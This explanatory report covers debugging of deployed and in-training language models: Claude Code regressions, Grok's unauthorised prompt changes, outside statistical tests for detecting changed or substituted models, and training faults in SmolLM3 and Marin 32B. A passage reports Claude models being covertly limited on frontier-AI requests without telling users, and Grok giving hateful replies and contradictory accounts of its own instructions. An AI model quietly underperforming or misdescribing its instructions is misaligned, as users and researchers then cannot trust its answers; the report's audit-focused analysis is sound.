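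Testing a 40-line prompt line by line, at 2,900 runs per version, would still take nearly 120,000 runs for each model. Even if every line were harmless, about two of the 40 would appear to matter by chance at the 5% significance level, so staff should retest any suspicious line on new tasks.

Ablation can also miss the combined effect of several lines. If a prompt contains one instruction to keep answers short and another to leave out explanations, removing either may change little because the other still keeps the model terse. This matters here because Anthropic wrote that the length limits did harm "in combination with other prompt changes". Staff can check for such effects by removing related lines as a group, or by starting from the old prompt and adding the new lines one by one.

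Other requests for brevity may have stayed in the prompt, since InfoQ reports that a Reddit user found some there after Anthropic had announced the reversal. The user wrote a script to counter them and saw better results, which InfoQ took as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. This support is weak because the script targeted five different habits at once and the report includes no controlled comparison.

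Another user quoted by InfoQ objected that Anthropic publishes benchmark results under one system prompt and then changes the prompt without telling anyone. Publishing each version of the prompt with its date would address this objection and let outsiders run their own ablations.

### Releasing changes in stages

In a staged release, a company gives a change to a small group first, compares that group with everyone else and extends the change only if the results are acceptable. Anthropic already did this in 2025 with small "canary" groups. After the 2026 episode, it promised gradual rollouts, broader evaluations and soak periods for any change that might make Claude less capable. A soak period is the minimum time a change must run before the next stage.

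The waiting time matters for faults that appear only in unusual conditions. Suppose a canary group produces 10,000 sessions a day, 3% of them resume after an hour's break, and a fault like the deleted reasoning cuts success in those sessions from 80% to 65%. The overall rate falls by 0.45 points, which takes about 125,000 sessions, or more than 12 days, to detect. If staff examine resumed sessions separately, they need about 135, and the first day provides 300. But they have to think of separating those sessions in advance, and a long soak period gives them some protection when they don't.

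Staged release can also help separate the effects of overlapping changes. From 26 March to 7 April 2026, the lower effort setting and the deleted-reasoning fault were both active. If Anthropic had assigned each change to its own random group of users, it could have measured the two effects separately. However, staged release slows improvement and temporarily gives some customers a different product from others.

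### Privacy limits on reading conversations

Anthropic's privacy and security controls limit when its engineers may read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that these limits kept engineers from examining the exchanges they needed to identify or reproduce faults.

The controls protect people who give Claude medical details, unpublished work and their employers' code. Most of them have not agreed to let an engineer read it. Wide access would increase the risk of snooping and leaks, and make any stolen staff account more damaging. An investigation into poor answers also has no obvious stopping point, since almost any conversation might contain a useful example. It is reasonable to accept slower debugging for this protection if the company builds other ways to find faults.

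Anthropic can obtain some conversations through voluntary reports, which users send with a command in Claude Code or a thumbs-down button in the apps. It credited such reports with helping it find the causes in both episodes. But people who send reports are not a random sample, so engineers can use their conversations to reproduce a fault but not to estimate how common it is. Timing is also a problem because, under the 30-day retention default then in force, conversations from the first day of the routing error would have been due for deletion around 4 September, when Anthropic deployed the fix.

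Other methods need no access to private text. Engineers can send their own test questions to the live servers or compare error counts by server, version and setting. Software can check whether a reply to an English prompt contains Thai characters and store only the result. After the 2025 episode, Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process and promised tools for investigating users' reports without sacrificing privacy.

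Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) describes a tool that could serve both aims. The tool, Anthropic Insights, produces aggregate data about real conversations. Three outside research groups designed studies for it, and Anthropic ran the data collection for them. A similar tool might count, for each software version, the conversations in which users complain that Claude has forgotten an instruction. However, Anthropic presented Insights as a tool for social research and did not mention debugging. Aggregate data would also lack the detail needed to reproduce a fault like the compiler's.

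Users can read their own logs without any of these restrictions. InfoQ describes how one user, Stella Laurenzo, audited 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Her findings are consistent with the lower effort setting and the deleted reasoning, although Anthropic's postmortem does not confirm all of them. Changes in her own work could also have contributed. Still, she had full transcripts covering a long period, and Anthropic's engineers could not freely examine such transcripts from their customers.

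### After April 2026

Anthropic has published little about whether it kept its promises. It made some repairs immediately, such as the exact top-k operation and the character tests. In 2025 it reported that it had developed more sensitive evaluations, but its evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems of 2026. Both can be true, because tests of the servers would not cover how Claude Code handles an idle session. The company does not appear to have published results from its continuous production tests or said how many staff now use the public version of Claude Code.

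Anthropic also does not appear to have published another postmortem of this kind by early December 2026. Its 27 November notice, *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), concerns failed requests, not worse answers. Complaints about quality have continued, however. Maier reports that within a week of Opus 5's release in July, users said it buried answers in explanation and rewrote large sections of code to fix small bugs. These may be traits of the new model rather than faults in how it was served. He argues more broadly that a seller can adjust the quality of a hosted model through settings the buyer cannot inspect.

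Anthropic deliberately limited two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in one area, although it had written in the April postmortem that it never intentionally degrades its models. In June, users noticed a passage in the models' 319-page system card that disclosed measures to "limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests about developing frontier language models, as quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Claude would still respond but would not tell the user about the limits, and that Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

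Anthropic's narrower 2025 promise ruled out lowering quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The June limits did not breach that promise, but they are hard to reconcile with the broader sentence from April. Anthropic argued that the limits kept the people most willing to break its terms from speeding up their work.

Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic apologised after an outcry and agreed to make the limits visible. Visibility matters for debugging as well as for trust. A researcher whose training code kept failing could have spent days looking for a mistake in it, because a deliberately weakened answer would have looked ordinary in their log.

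## Grok's altered instructions, and testing a served model from outside

Anthropic had internally tested the prompt line that made Claude Code worse, but at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, an employee changed the system prompt of the chatbot Grok in May 2025 without the required review. In July, a software update reactivated old instructions. Both changes affected the version of Grok that replies to posts on the social network X, so its answers were public.

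### The changes of May and July 2025

xAI had already reversed one prompt change that year. In February, users found an instruction that made Grok ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. They could find it because xAI left Grok's prompts open to users. Fortune (2025) quotes Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, who said that the company reverted the change once people pointed it out and that "the system is working as it should". This is only half right, because xAI had let the change through in the first place. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, reproduces a deleted post in which Babuschkin wrote that an employee had pushed a prompt change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation".

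| | May 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Change | New instruction to give a specific response on a political topic | Code update that added deprecated (retired) instructions |
| Start | 14 May, about 3:15 am | 7 July, about 11 pm Pacific time |
| Effect | Claims about "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated replies | Antisemitic and pro-Nazi replies |
| Duration | A few hours, according to press reports | 16 hours, according to xAI |
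| How xAI found the cause | An investigation it did not describe | Ablations of the instructions |
| Remedy | Reversed the change | Disabled the bot, removed the code and restructured the system |

Users revealed the May fault by posting Grok's replies to questions about baseball salaries and the renaming of a streaming service. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that CNBC got similar replies when it tried, which confirmed that the posts were not forgeries. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the behaviour stopped within a few hours and that someone deleted many of the replies. Deleting them limited the harm but also removed evidence outsiders could have used to work out how many conversations the change had affected.

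xAI published its explanation late the next day. It blamed an "unauthorized modification" and, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) records, admitted that someone had circumvented its code review process for prompt changes. It did not publish the instruction. Some people asked Grok instead, and got conflicting answers. It told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote the claim. Yet *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* quotes Grok as saying that its system prompt told it to accept the claim as real. A language model can invent an account of its own instructions, so neither answer can replace a saved copy of the prompt.

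Two updates could have caused Grok's offensive replies in July. On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly", as CBS News reports, and the replies came to public attention the following Tuesday. xAI later traced them to a different update, made late on Monday 7 July to an "upstream code path", meaning software that handles a request before the model does. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said this update unexpectedly added deprecated instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts.

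Sixteen hours after 11 pm Pacific time is 3 pm the next day, or 6 pm on the US east coast. This matches PolitiFact's report that Grok began to disown its earlier posts at around 6 pm Eastern. xAI wrote that it had observed the replies that morning and immediately begun investigating. Even if staff first saw them at noon Pacific, the bot kept running for another three hours. A company that can switch off a public bot should do so before it looks for the cause, because it can investigate using saved conversations.

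xAI ran "multiple ablations and experiments" on the instructions to find the harmful wording. Willison (2025) reproduces the three lines xAI blamed. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, another to reflect the tone, context and language of the post, and the third to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. xAI concluded that these lines led Grok to put engagement above its core values and to reinforce hateful views already in a thread.

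The explanation is plausible, because a bot that imitates the tone of a hateful thread is likely to produce hateful replies. But xAI didn't publish how often Grok gave offensive replies with and without the lines. Suppose staff had rerun 500 of the affected threads and found offensive replies in 60 with all three lines, 45 with the first one removed and 5 with all three removed. Such figures would have helped readers judge how much each line mattered and whether the lines did more harm together. The number of offensive replies that remained without the lines would also have helped them assess Musk's earlier, more general explanation that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts".

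### What a change record has to contain

A change record for a system prompt should let an investigator reconstruct who changed what, who agreed to it, and which users received it. xAI disclosed some of this for each incident:

| Item | May 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Author | An employee, not named | Not disclosed |
| Reviewer | None, because the author bypassed review | Not disclosed |
| Time of the change | Disclosed | Disclosed |
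| Exact difference | A general description only | Three lines quoted, but not the full instructions or the code |
| Approval | Not approved | Not disclosed |
| Deployment | The response bot on X, with no end time | The bot on X, for 16 hours |

The company had good reason not to name the employee who made the May change, since doing so would have exposed that person to a great deal of abuse. The internal record should still include the name, because investigators may have to check what else the same account changed. Withholding the text of the change is harder to justify, because the public had already seen its effects and outsiders needed the wording to test whether it would produce them.

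Small imprecisions also matter. xAI gave the May time in Pacific Standard Time, although California was on daylight time, so the stated time, read literally, is an hour later than the one xAI probably meant. Its July post referred to an instruction to "follow the tone and context" of the user, but the line it had quoted was worded differently. An internal record should use a single time standard and store the old and new text in full, so that software can show exactly which characters changed.

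Recording changes does not prevent unauthorised ones, so the servers need to enforce approval. One method uses a hash, a short code calculated from a text. If anyone alters even one character of the text, the hash will almost certainly be different. When a reviewer approves a prompt, software adds its hash to a list. Before using a prompt, the server calculates its hash again, logs it, and stops if the hash is not on the list. This could have blocked the May change if the person who made it could not also edit the list.

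The same check might have missed the July fault. If the server had hashed the stored prompt file, the result could have matched the approved version even though another program added the old instructions afterwards. The check therefore has to cover all the fixed instructions that reach the model, after every program has added its part. Operators also need to save that assembled text, which software that follows OpenTelemetry's defaults would not do.

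After the May incident, xAI promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to watch around the clock for incidents that automated systems missed. In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (July 2025), lawmakers asked what those checks were, whether xAI had followed a different process for the 4 July update, and whether it had seen warning signs before release. xAI does not appear to have published a detailed answer. If the monitoring team was already working on the night of 7 July, it failed to stop the replies for most of a day.

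Prompt changes deserve this care because xAI uses the prompt as a safety measure. According to xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), system prompts help make its models refuse harmful requests and instruct them not to deceive users. Anyone who can edit the prompt without review can weaken that safeguard. Under the same framework, xAI "may perform a post-mortem" after a seriously harmful event, but it does not commit to one.

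### Published prompts as evidence

xAI's most useful response to the May incident was to start publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code. It promised that the public could review and comment on "every prompt change that we make to Grok", as IT-Online reports. This gave outsiders the kind of dated prompt history that users of ChatGPT and Claude Code had lacked when they tried to explain those models' faults.

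The July incident showed the limits of this evidence. Willison looked for the line about political correctness in the history of xAI's published prompts and did not find it. xAI describes the repository as containing prompts for both its chat assistant and the bot on X, so the repository's scope does not explain the line's absence. xAI's code may have added the line separately from the published file. Willison also noted that xAI updated the repository by hand, and recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes live. Automatic publication would prevent forgotten updates, but it would miss text added elsewhere unless xAI published the assembled instructions.

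A public repository shows which prompt a company says it uses, but readers cannot confirm from it that the company is using that prompt. A company could publish one prompt and run another, deliberately or by mistake.

The repository was more useful to outsiders a week later. According to Willison (2025), xAI found that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, searched the web and picked up a viral meme from the July incident. When asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk had said. xAI changed the prompts to correct this and published the changes. Outsiders then had both a description of the fault and the new wording, so they could check whether the repair worked.

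It is less clear that xAI has kept its promise since then. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of nine AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, reported that the repository was last updated in December 2025. It seems unlikely that the prompts for a product under constant development went unchanged after that. The index credited only xAI and Anthropic with publishing prompts for their deployed models, while Willison wrote in spring 2026 that Anthropic was the only major lab to do so for its chat products. Anthropic's published prompts are also incomplete, since they leave out the descriptions of Claude's tools and do not cover the API.

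Outsiders can learn little about how a model will behave from its prompt, even if the prompt is complete and accurate. Tech Policy Press' *Making AI safe requires more than constraining its instructions* argues that safety assessments must examine outputs as well as instructions. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* recommends that companies also publish a behaviour specification like OpenAI's Model Spec. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026) explains that signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to including both a description of intended behaviour and the system prompt in their model reports. xAI has signed the code's safety chapter. But a prompt in a report is still the company's own statement, and anyone who wants to check it has to test the model.

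### Comparing answers from two sources

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for customers who use a model through an API and cannot inspect the servers. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the API and to a trusted reference, such as a copy of the model's published weights, then calculates whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. Outsiders have no weights to run for a closed model such as Grok. They can use earlier answers from the same API as the reference, but this detects only changes, and the earlier version may already have been faulty.

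The test uses a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It requires a measure of similarity between two answers, k. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both answers have the same token; dividing by the length gives a value between 0 and 1. If y and y′ are two reference answers to a prompt, and z and z′ are two API answers to it, then

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

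where E means the average. The tester averages the result over all prompts. If both sources produce the same distribution of answers, answers from different sources are as similar on average as answers from the same source, and the MMD is zero. With a limited sample, the estimate will vary around zero.

Suppose the prompt asks for a fruit in two words. The reference returns "red apple" four times, and the API returns "green pear" three times and "green apple" once. The reference answers are identical, so their average similarity is 1. Among the six pairs of API answers, three match fully and three match in one word, so the average is 0.75. Of the 16 pairs with one answer from each source, four match in one word and the rest don't match, so the average is 0.125. The MMD is therefore 1 + 0.75 − 2 × 0.125 = 1.5.

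To find out whether chance could produce this value, the tester uses a permutation test, which divides the eight answers into two groups of four in every possible way. Of the 70 ways, only the original grouping and the same grouping with the two groups swapped give an MMD of 1.5 or more, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. This is the lowest p-value possible with eight answers, so stronger evidence would require more answers. Gao and colleagues also used another method that repeatedly drew both groups from the reference. It can detect differences more reliably but needs many more reference answers.

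In their simulations, they used 25 prompts, about ten answers per prompt and answers of up to 50 tokens. They tried to detect watermarks (statistical patterns that mark text as machine-made) and quantisation, which stores weights as less precise numbers to save memory. The test's median power, meaning the share of trials in which it detected a real difference, was 77.4%. The median hides large differences between cases:

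| Model | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | No change (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% | 6% |

The test flagged Gemma 2 with 8-bit weights no more often than it flagged the unchanged model. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a provider has changed nothing. The test was much better at detecting a switch to a different model, and in the simulations it caught every one except some between members of the Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

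Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider offers a particular model) for four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights. At the 1% significance level they used, less than one false alarm would be expected among 31 endpoints. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One author, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses the connection and states that the team did not share its results with any provider before publication.

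A difference does not have to mean worse answers, because the MMD was only moderately related to differences in accuracy on a set of coding problems. But some differences were large, with Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model.

### Tracking log probabilities

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that repeating such a test every hour would cost $146 a year for one endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices. Their own method costs $0.14. They send the letter "x", request one token in reply, and collect the log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. Each reply therefore contains several precise numbers as well as the token.

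These numbers vary slightly even when nobody has changed the model, because servers process requests in different batches and on different chips. The researchers therefore average each token's log probability over several requests. They then calculate the mean absolute difference between the averages from two periods and use a permutation test to judge whether it is larger than chance would explain. If three tokens had averages of −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 last week and −0.62, −1.05 and −3.30 this week, the differences would be 0.12, 0.15 and 0.30, with a mean of 0.19.

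The team tested the method on 290 versions of five small open-weight models, altered by further training, removing weights or adding random noise. The method could detect a single step of ordinary training. It scored 0.915 overall at separating changed models from unchanged ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Model equality testing scored 0.670, and a comparison of accuracy on 100 algebra questions scored 0.878. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes to a model than ordinary training does.

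Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 440 false alarms a year for each endpoint. To avoid this, they flagged a change only when the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, including one in xAI's Grok 4. Thirty-four of the 37 were in open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same because anyone can download a fixed copy of the weights.

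Many providers do not return log probabilities. Of the 710 working endpoints the team tried on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, only 23% did. A provider can also block the cheapest form of the test by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models used through OpenRouter, but not through OpenAI's own API. The researchers did not establish why.

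Neither Grok incident would have been easy to catch this way. xAI had changed the instructions of the bot on X, so someone monitoring xAI's API might have seen nothing unusual. Chauvin and colleagues also sampled only once an hour in their live monitoring. They compared 24 samples with the next 24, so a fault that lasted four hours would have affected only four samples. Sending one request a minute would collect 24 samples in 24 minutes and cost about $8.50 a year, but the tester would still need access to the product that had changed.

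### Substituted models and proofs of inference

Some customers doubt whether a reseller is providing the advertised model at all. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined shadow APIs, which are unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. It combined model equality testing with LLMmap, a fingerprinting method that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model with the closest answers. LLMmap's designers made it insensitive to small updates, so it is suited to detecting substitution but not gradual change. On mathematics and science questions, the models that one shadow API sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both gave answers that differed statistically from those of the official models. According to the paper, passing the equality test does not certify that a service is providing the model faithfully, because the test covers only the sampled questions.

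A provider could offer stronger evidence by proving that each answer came from a particular set of weights. Chauvin and colleagues describe two systems for doing this, both of which need the provider's cooperation. zkLLM produces a cryptographic proof without revealing the weights, but each proof takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. TOPLOC uses compact fingerprints of the model's calculations and is much faster. Because xAI blamed the instructions for both Grok incidents, a proof would have had to cover the system prompt as well as the weights to detect them.

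| Method | What the tester needs | What it can detect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Many answers and a trusted reference | Different models, and some quantisation, watermarks and fine-tuning | Under $1 per audit in 2024; about $146 a year for hourly use |
| Repeated benchmark | Questions with known answers | Changes that affect accuracy | About $332 a year for 100 algebra questions every hour |
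| Log probability tracking | An API that returns log probabilities | Very small changes to the weights, and possibly changes to prompts or hardware | About $0.14 a year for hourly use |
| Fingerprinting | Answers from known models | Substitution of one known model for another | One set of questions per check |
| Proof of inference | The provider's cooperation | Use of weights other than the agreed ones | Minutes per proof with zkLLM, much less with TOPLOC |

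### What outsiders still cannot learn

Outsiders can use these tests to learn that a service changed and roughly when, but usually not why. New weights, a different system prompt and a new type of chip can all alter log probabilities, and Chauvin and colleagues did not try to distinguish between them. The tests also cannot reveal who made a change or whether anyone approved it.

A published prompt history can help a tester narrow down why a model's answers changed. If they change on the day a company publishes a new prompt, the tester can run the old and new prompts on the same model through its API and see whether the difference reappears. If the history has no entry for that day, the cause may be an unpublished prompt, but it could equally be a server change. Comparing prompts this way would be difficult for the bot on X because the bot also reads the surrounding thread and can search the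 web, and xAI adds its own prefix to some API requests.

Outsiders need the provider's change record to go further, and providers may refuse to share it. When Chauvin and colleagues asked several companies about suspected changes in mid-2025, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

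## SmolLM3: restarting a training run after a hidden fault

Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open AI models, published a detailed account of an entire training run, including the mistakes. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how staff trained SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion weights, on 384 GPUs. After about 1 trillion of a planned 11 trillion tokens, they noticed a fault that had been there since the first step, so they discarded the work and started again.

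Nobody had approved SmolLM3 for use yet, so the relevant limit was the team's expectation that it should be ahead of its predecessor, SmolLM2, at every stage of training. SmolLM3 was larger than SmolLM2, which had 1.7 billion weights, and it had better training data.

### Three faults before the hidden one

Within hours of the first launch, the number of tokens processed per second fell sharply. Compared with the team's smaller trial runs, the dataset was larger (24 terabytes), the run had many more steps, and the hardware might have deteriorated. Monitoring logs showed that the fall coincided with delays in reading from disk. The shared storage was nearly full and was moving parts of the dataset elsewhere during training, so the team copied the data to each machine's own drives.

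Sharp drops in training speed continued. Staff could reproduce them on any single machine, which ruled out faulty hardware. They then cut the planned number of steps from 3.2 million to 32,000, and the drops became smaller. This pointed to the data loader, the program that feeds text to the model. It was building an index that grew with the number of steps. Staff replaced the loader with the one they had used for SmolLM2.

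The replacement read long documents from start to finish, so one poor file could fill a whole batch. This made the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, noisier. Staff spent about an hour reshuffling the data and then relaunched the run.

### A larger model behind a smaller one

For two days, the logs showed no sign of a problem. But Hugging Face's software also evaluated every saved checkpoint, and staff compared the scores with those of SmolLM2, a smaller model, at the same stage of training. At around 1 trillion tokens, SmolLM3's scores were still rising, but too slowly, and were lower than SmolLM2's. Hugging Face says the evaluations lagged overall and doesn't name a particular benchmark. The tests it had chosen for SmolLM3 covered academic knowledge, school science, common sense, mathematics and code.

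Staff could make this comparison because Hugging Face had kept checkpoints from the middle of the SmolLM2 run. The finished SmolLM2 would not have been a fair comparison for a model less than a tenth of the way through its training. Saved weights are also more useful than saved scores, because staff can run the same tests on both models with the same prompts.

To match the stages, staff need to know how many tokens each model processed per step. Hugging Face's *SmolLM2-1.7B Intermediate Checkpoints* has a checkpoint every 125,000 steps, or about 250 billion tokens. According to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3 Checkpoints*, SmolLM3 processed 2,359,296 tokens per step. SmolLM2 therefore reached one trillion tokens at about step 500,000, and SmolLM3 at about step 424,000. At the same step number, SmolLM3 had processed about 18% more tokens, so matching the models by step would have hidden part of the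 gap.

A single benchmark would have been weak evidence. Suppose SmolLM2 answers 52% of 1,000 questions correctly and SmolLM3 answers 49%. The standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points, so chance could easily explain the three-point gap. If the average gap over nine such benchmarks is also three points, its standard error is about 0.75 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

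The loss curve did not reveal the fault because the loss fell smoothly, as it does in a healthy run. Staff also had no target value to compare it with. They could not use SmolLM2's loss because SmolLM3 had different training data and a different tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens), and either change alters the loss even if the model is no better or worse.

### Tracing the fault to the random seeds

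Staff had already tested SmolLM3's architecture and data changes in ablations, so they turned to the training software. The most obvious untested difference from SmolLM2 was tensor parallelism, which splits each large table of weights between GPUs. Each GPU calculates part of the result, and the parts are then combined. SmolLM2 had fit on one GPU, but Hugging Face estimated that SmolLM3 needed about 74 of a GPU's 80 gigabytes of memory, so staff split each copy of the model between two GPUs.

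A model's weights start as random numbers, generated from a number called a seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence, which lets staff repeat an experiment. In this run, both GPUs had the same seed, so if the first drew 0.3 and −0.1 for its half of a table of weights, the second drew the same numbers for its half instead of new ones.

Two parts of a network that start with identical weights and connections also receive identical corrections, so they stay identical and provide only the capacity of one. In the extreme case, a 3-billion-weight model would have had the capacity of a much smaller one. Hugging Face says more cautiously that the starting weights were correlated, which made learning less efficient.

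The team had not suspected tensor parallelism because its 3-billion-weight trial runs had used it and given sensible results. But those trials compared one version of SmolLM3 with another, so the fault would largely have cancelled out if both had it. Hugging Face's standard 1-billion-weight trials kept each copy of the model on one GPU, so the fault could not occur there.

To test the suspicion, staff trained a 1.7-billion-weight model with SmolLM3's architecture, data and settings, once with tensor parallelism and once without. The model trained with tensor parallelism had a higher loss and lower scores. Staff compared the two sets of weights, examined the code and found the repeated seed. The repair adds each GPU's position to the seed, so a seed of 42 stays 42 on the first GPU and becomes 43 on the second.

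The team repeated the experiment, and the split and unsplit versions now matched. They also trained two models of 3 billion weights, one with SmolLM2's architecture and data and one with SmolLM3's. As expected, both beat the original SmolLM2, and the SmolLM3 version did best. The team had found and fixed the fault within a day of noticing the gap.

The fault could have been caught sooner if someone had thought to check the correlation between the two halves of a table before launch. Software could calculate this in seconds, and the result would be close to 0 for independent random halves and 1 for identical ones.

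### What to save during training

Restarting needed only corrected code and the original data and settings. Resuming an interrupted run, or repeating one to investigate it, needs more:

| Saved item | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Weights | Staff have to begin training again |
| Optimiser state: running averages of recent corrections to each weight | The first updates after resuming may be the wrong size, and the loss may jump |
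| Learning-rate position: how far the run has moved through its schedule of update sizes | Updates become larger or smaller than planned |
| Place in the data | The model sees some text twice and may miss other text |
| Random states: the current position of each random number generator | Training can continue, but staff cannot repeat it exactly |
| Configuration: data mixture, batch size, seed, division between GPUs | Staff may continue with different settings without noticing |
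| Code version | A repair or a new fault may change the result |
| Software environment: versions of libraries and drivers | An update elsewhere may change speed or results |

The learning rate sets the size of each update. According to Hugging Face's release announcement, *SmolLM3* (2025), the rate rose to 0.0002 over 2,000 steps, stayed there for most of the run and fell steadily to zero over the last 10%. Halfway through that final phase, it should be 0.0001. If the software lost its place in the schedule and returned to 0.0002, the updates would be twice as large as planned. Hugging Face's *SmolLM2 nanotron checkpoints* include optimiser states and a version saved before the rate began to fall, so that other developers can continue training at the constant rate.

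Random states take up little space. One checkpoint on Hugging Face has a separate file of about 15 kilobytes for each GPU position. The files have to be separate because some random choices should differ between GPUs while others should match. A code change on GitHub addressed the opposite of SmolLM3's fault. GPUs working on the same copy of a model were receiving different random numbers for selecting documents. Some programs also have several random number generators. The engineering blog MegaCpp describes an afternoon spent investigating why two supposedly identical runs differed, which happened because someone had seeded all but one of the generators.

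SmolLM3's configuration alone would not have exposed the fault, because the seed in it could be the same before and after the repair. Only the code that used the seed had changed, so an investigator would need the code version to explain why the same settings produced different weights. Hugging Face also warns that an unrelated library update can cause days of debugging.

The data files also depend on software. Argonne National Laboratory's *pretraining llms* (2026), a set of training slides, advises developers to fix the tokenizer version, because changing it makes all the stored tokens outdated. With the same seed, data files and weights, each run should then receive the same batches. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, trained the same model on two machines more than a month apart and got weights that were identical to the last bit. When a setup is this repeatable,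 any difference after a code change is a sign that the change affected the results.

Checkpoints also need backups. On the last day of training an earlier model, StarCoder, a forgotten command deleted the whole checkpoint folder. Hugging Face had saved a copy the day before and lost only a day's work. It now saves a checkpoint every two hours, uploads it to remote storage, and deletes the local copy only after confirming the upload.

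### Continuing, going back or starting again

Fixing a fault and continuing the run keeps all the training done so far, which suits faults that have not damaged the weights, such as slow storage. This would not have helped SmolLM3, because the corrected seeds affect only the starting weights, and the model had already trained for two days from the wrong ones.

Going back to an earlier checkpoint loses only the training done since then, but this only helps if the checkpoint is free of the fault. Every SmolLM3 checkpoint had the fault, even the earliest, because the run had started from faulty weights. Staff could have tried adding random noise to one half of the weights to make the halves differ, but they would have risked a month of training on an untested repair.

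Restarting was therefore the sensible choice, and it was still affordable. The final run took 276,480 GPU hours, or about 25,000 per trillion tokens. Hugging Face puts the restart and debugging at 46,080 GPU hours, about 17% of the final run. It expected that continuing the original run would produce a model about as good as SmolLM2 that had cost almost twice as much to train. If staff had noticed the fault only at 8 trillion tokens, restarting would have meant discarding about 200,000 GPU hours of work, and they might have been more willing to accept a slightly disappointing model.

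### Marin 32B: two repairs from checkpoints

Marin, an open project that publishes its training runs as they happen, saved most of its work on a model with 32 billion weights. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that persistent loss spikes began at about step 70,000. Marin had tolerated earlier, smaller spikes because the model recovered quickly.

According to Marin's log of the problem, unusually large weight updates always came before the loss spikes. The team tried to continue training with a fix, first by tightening a limit on the corrections calculated from each batch, then by limiting or skipping large updates. These measures may have softened the spikes but did not stop them. The team also accidentally turned off the limit on updates for a few thousand steps, which may have made the problem worse.

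By step 80,000, after 2.68 trillion tokens, the spikes had become unmanageable. Marin returned to the checkpoint from that step and rebuilt its optimiser state, including the history of update sizes that the limit relied on. The run was stable for a few thousand steps before the spikes returned, and switching to a different optimiser also failed to stop them.

The team then changed the architecture by adding QK-Norm, which rescales the numbers a model uses to calculate how strongly tokens influence one another. They loaded the weights from step 80,000 into the new design and raised the learning rate gradually over 1,000 steps. The loss jumped at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, less than 0.5% of the training already done, and the spikes disappeared.

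Marin's original design had also lacked QK-Norm from the first step, but its checkpoint was worth keeping because the weights contained useful learning and the team could add QK-Norm to them. SmolLM3's problem was in the weights themselves.

Marin needed a second repair in the final phase, which ran from step 160,000 to step 192,000. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored about 22 percentage points below the weakest model in the comparison. Marin found that the training data included GSM8K test questions. Staff had updated the software to remove them, but the cluster was still using an older stored copy. The questions in the training data were formatted differently from the standard test, and Marin concluded that training on them had lowered the model's score on that test instead of raising it. Marin could still rerun the final phase, whereas OpenAI found the goblins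 in its fine-tuning data only after releasing the affected models.

The loss curve exposed another fault. Near step 190,000, the training loss shifted to a new level and stayed there, while the loss on separate validation text did not change. This suggested that the training data had changed and that the model was sound. Marin had been choosing the order of the data with the formula

p(x) = (a·x + b) mod N

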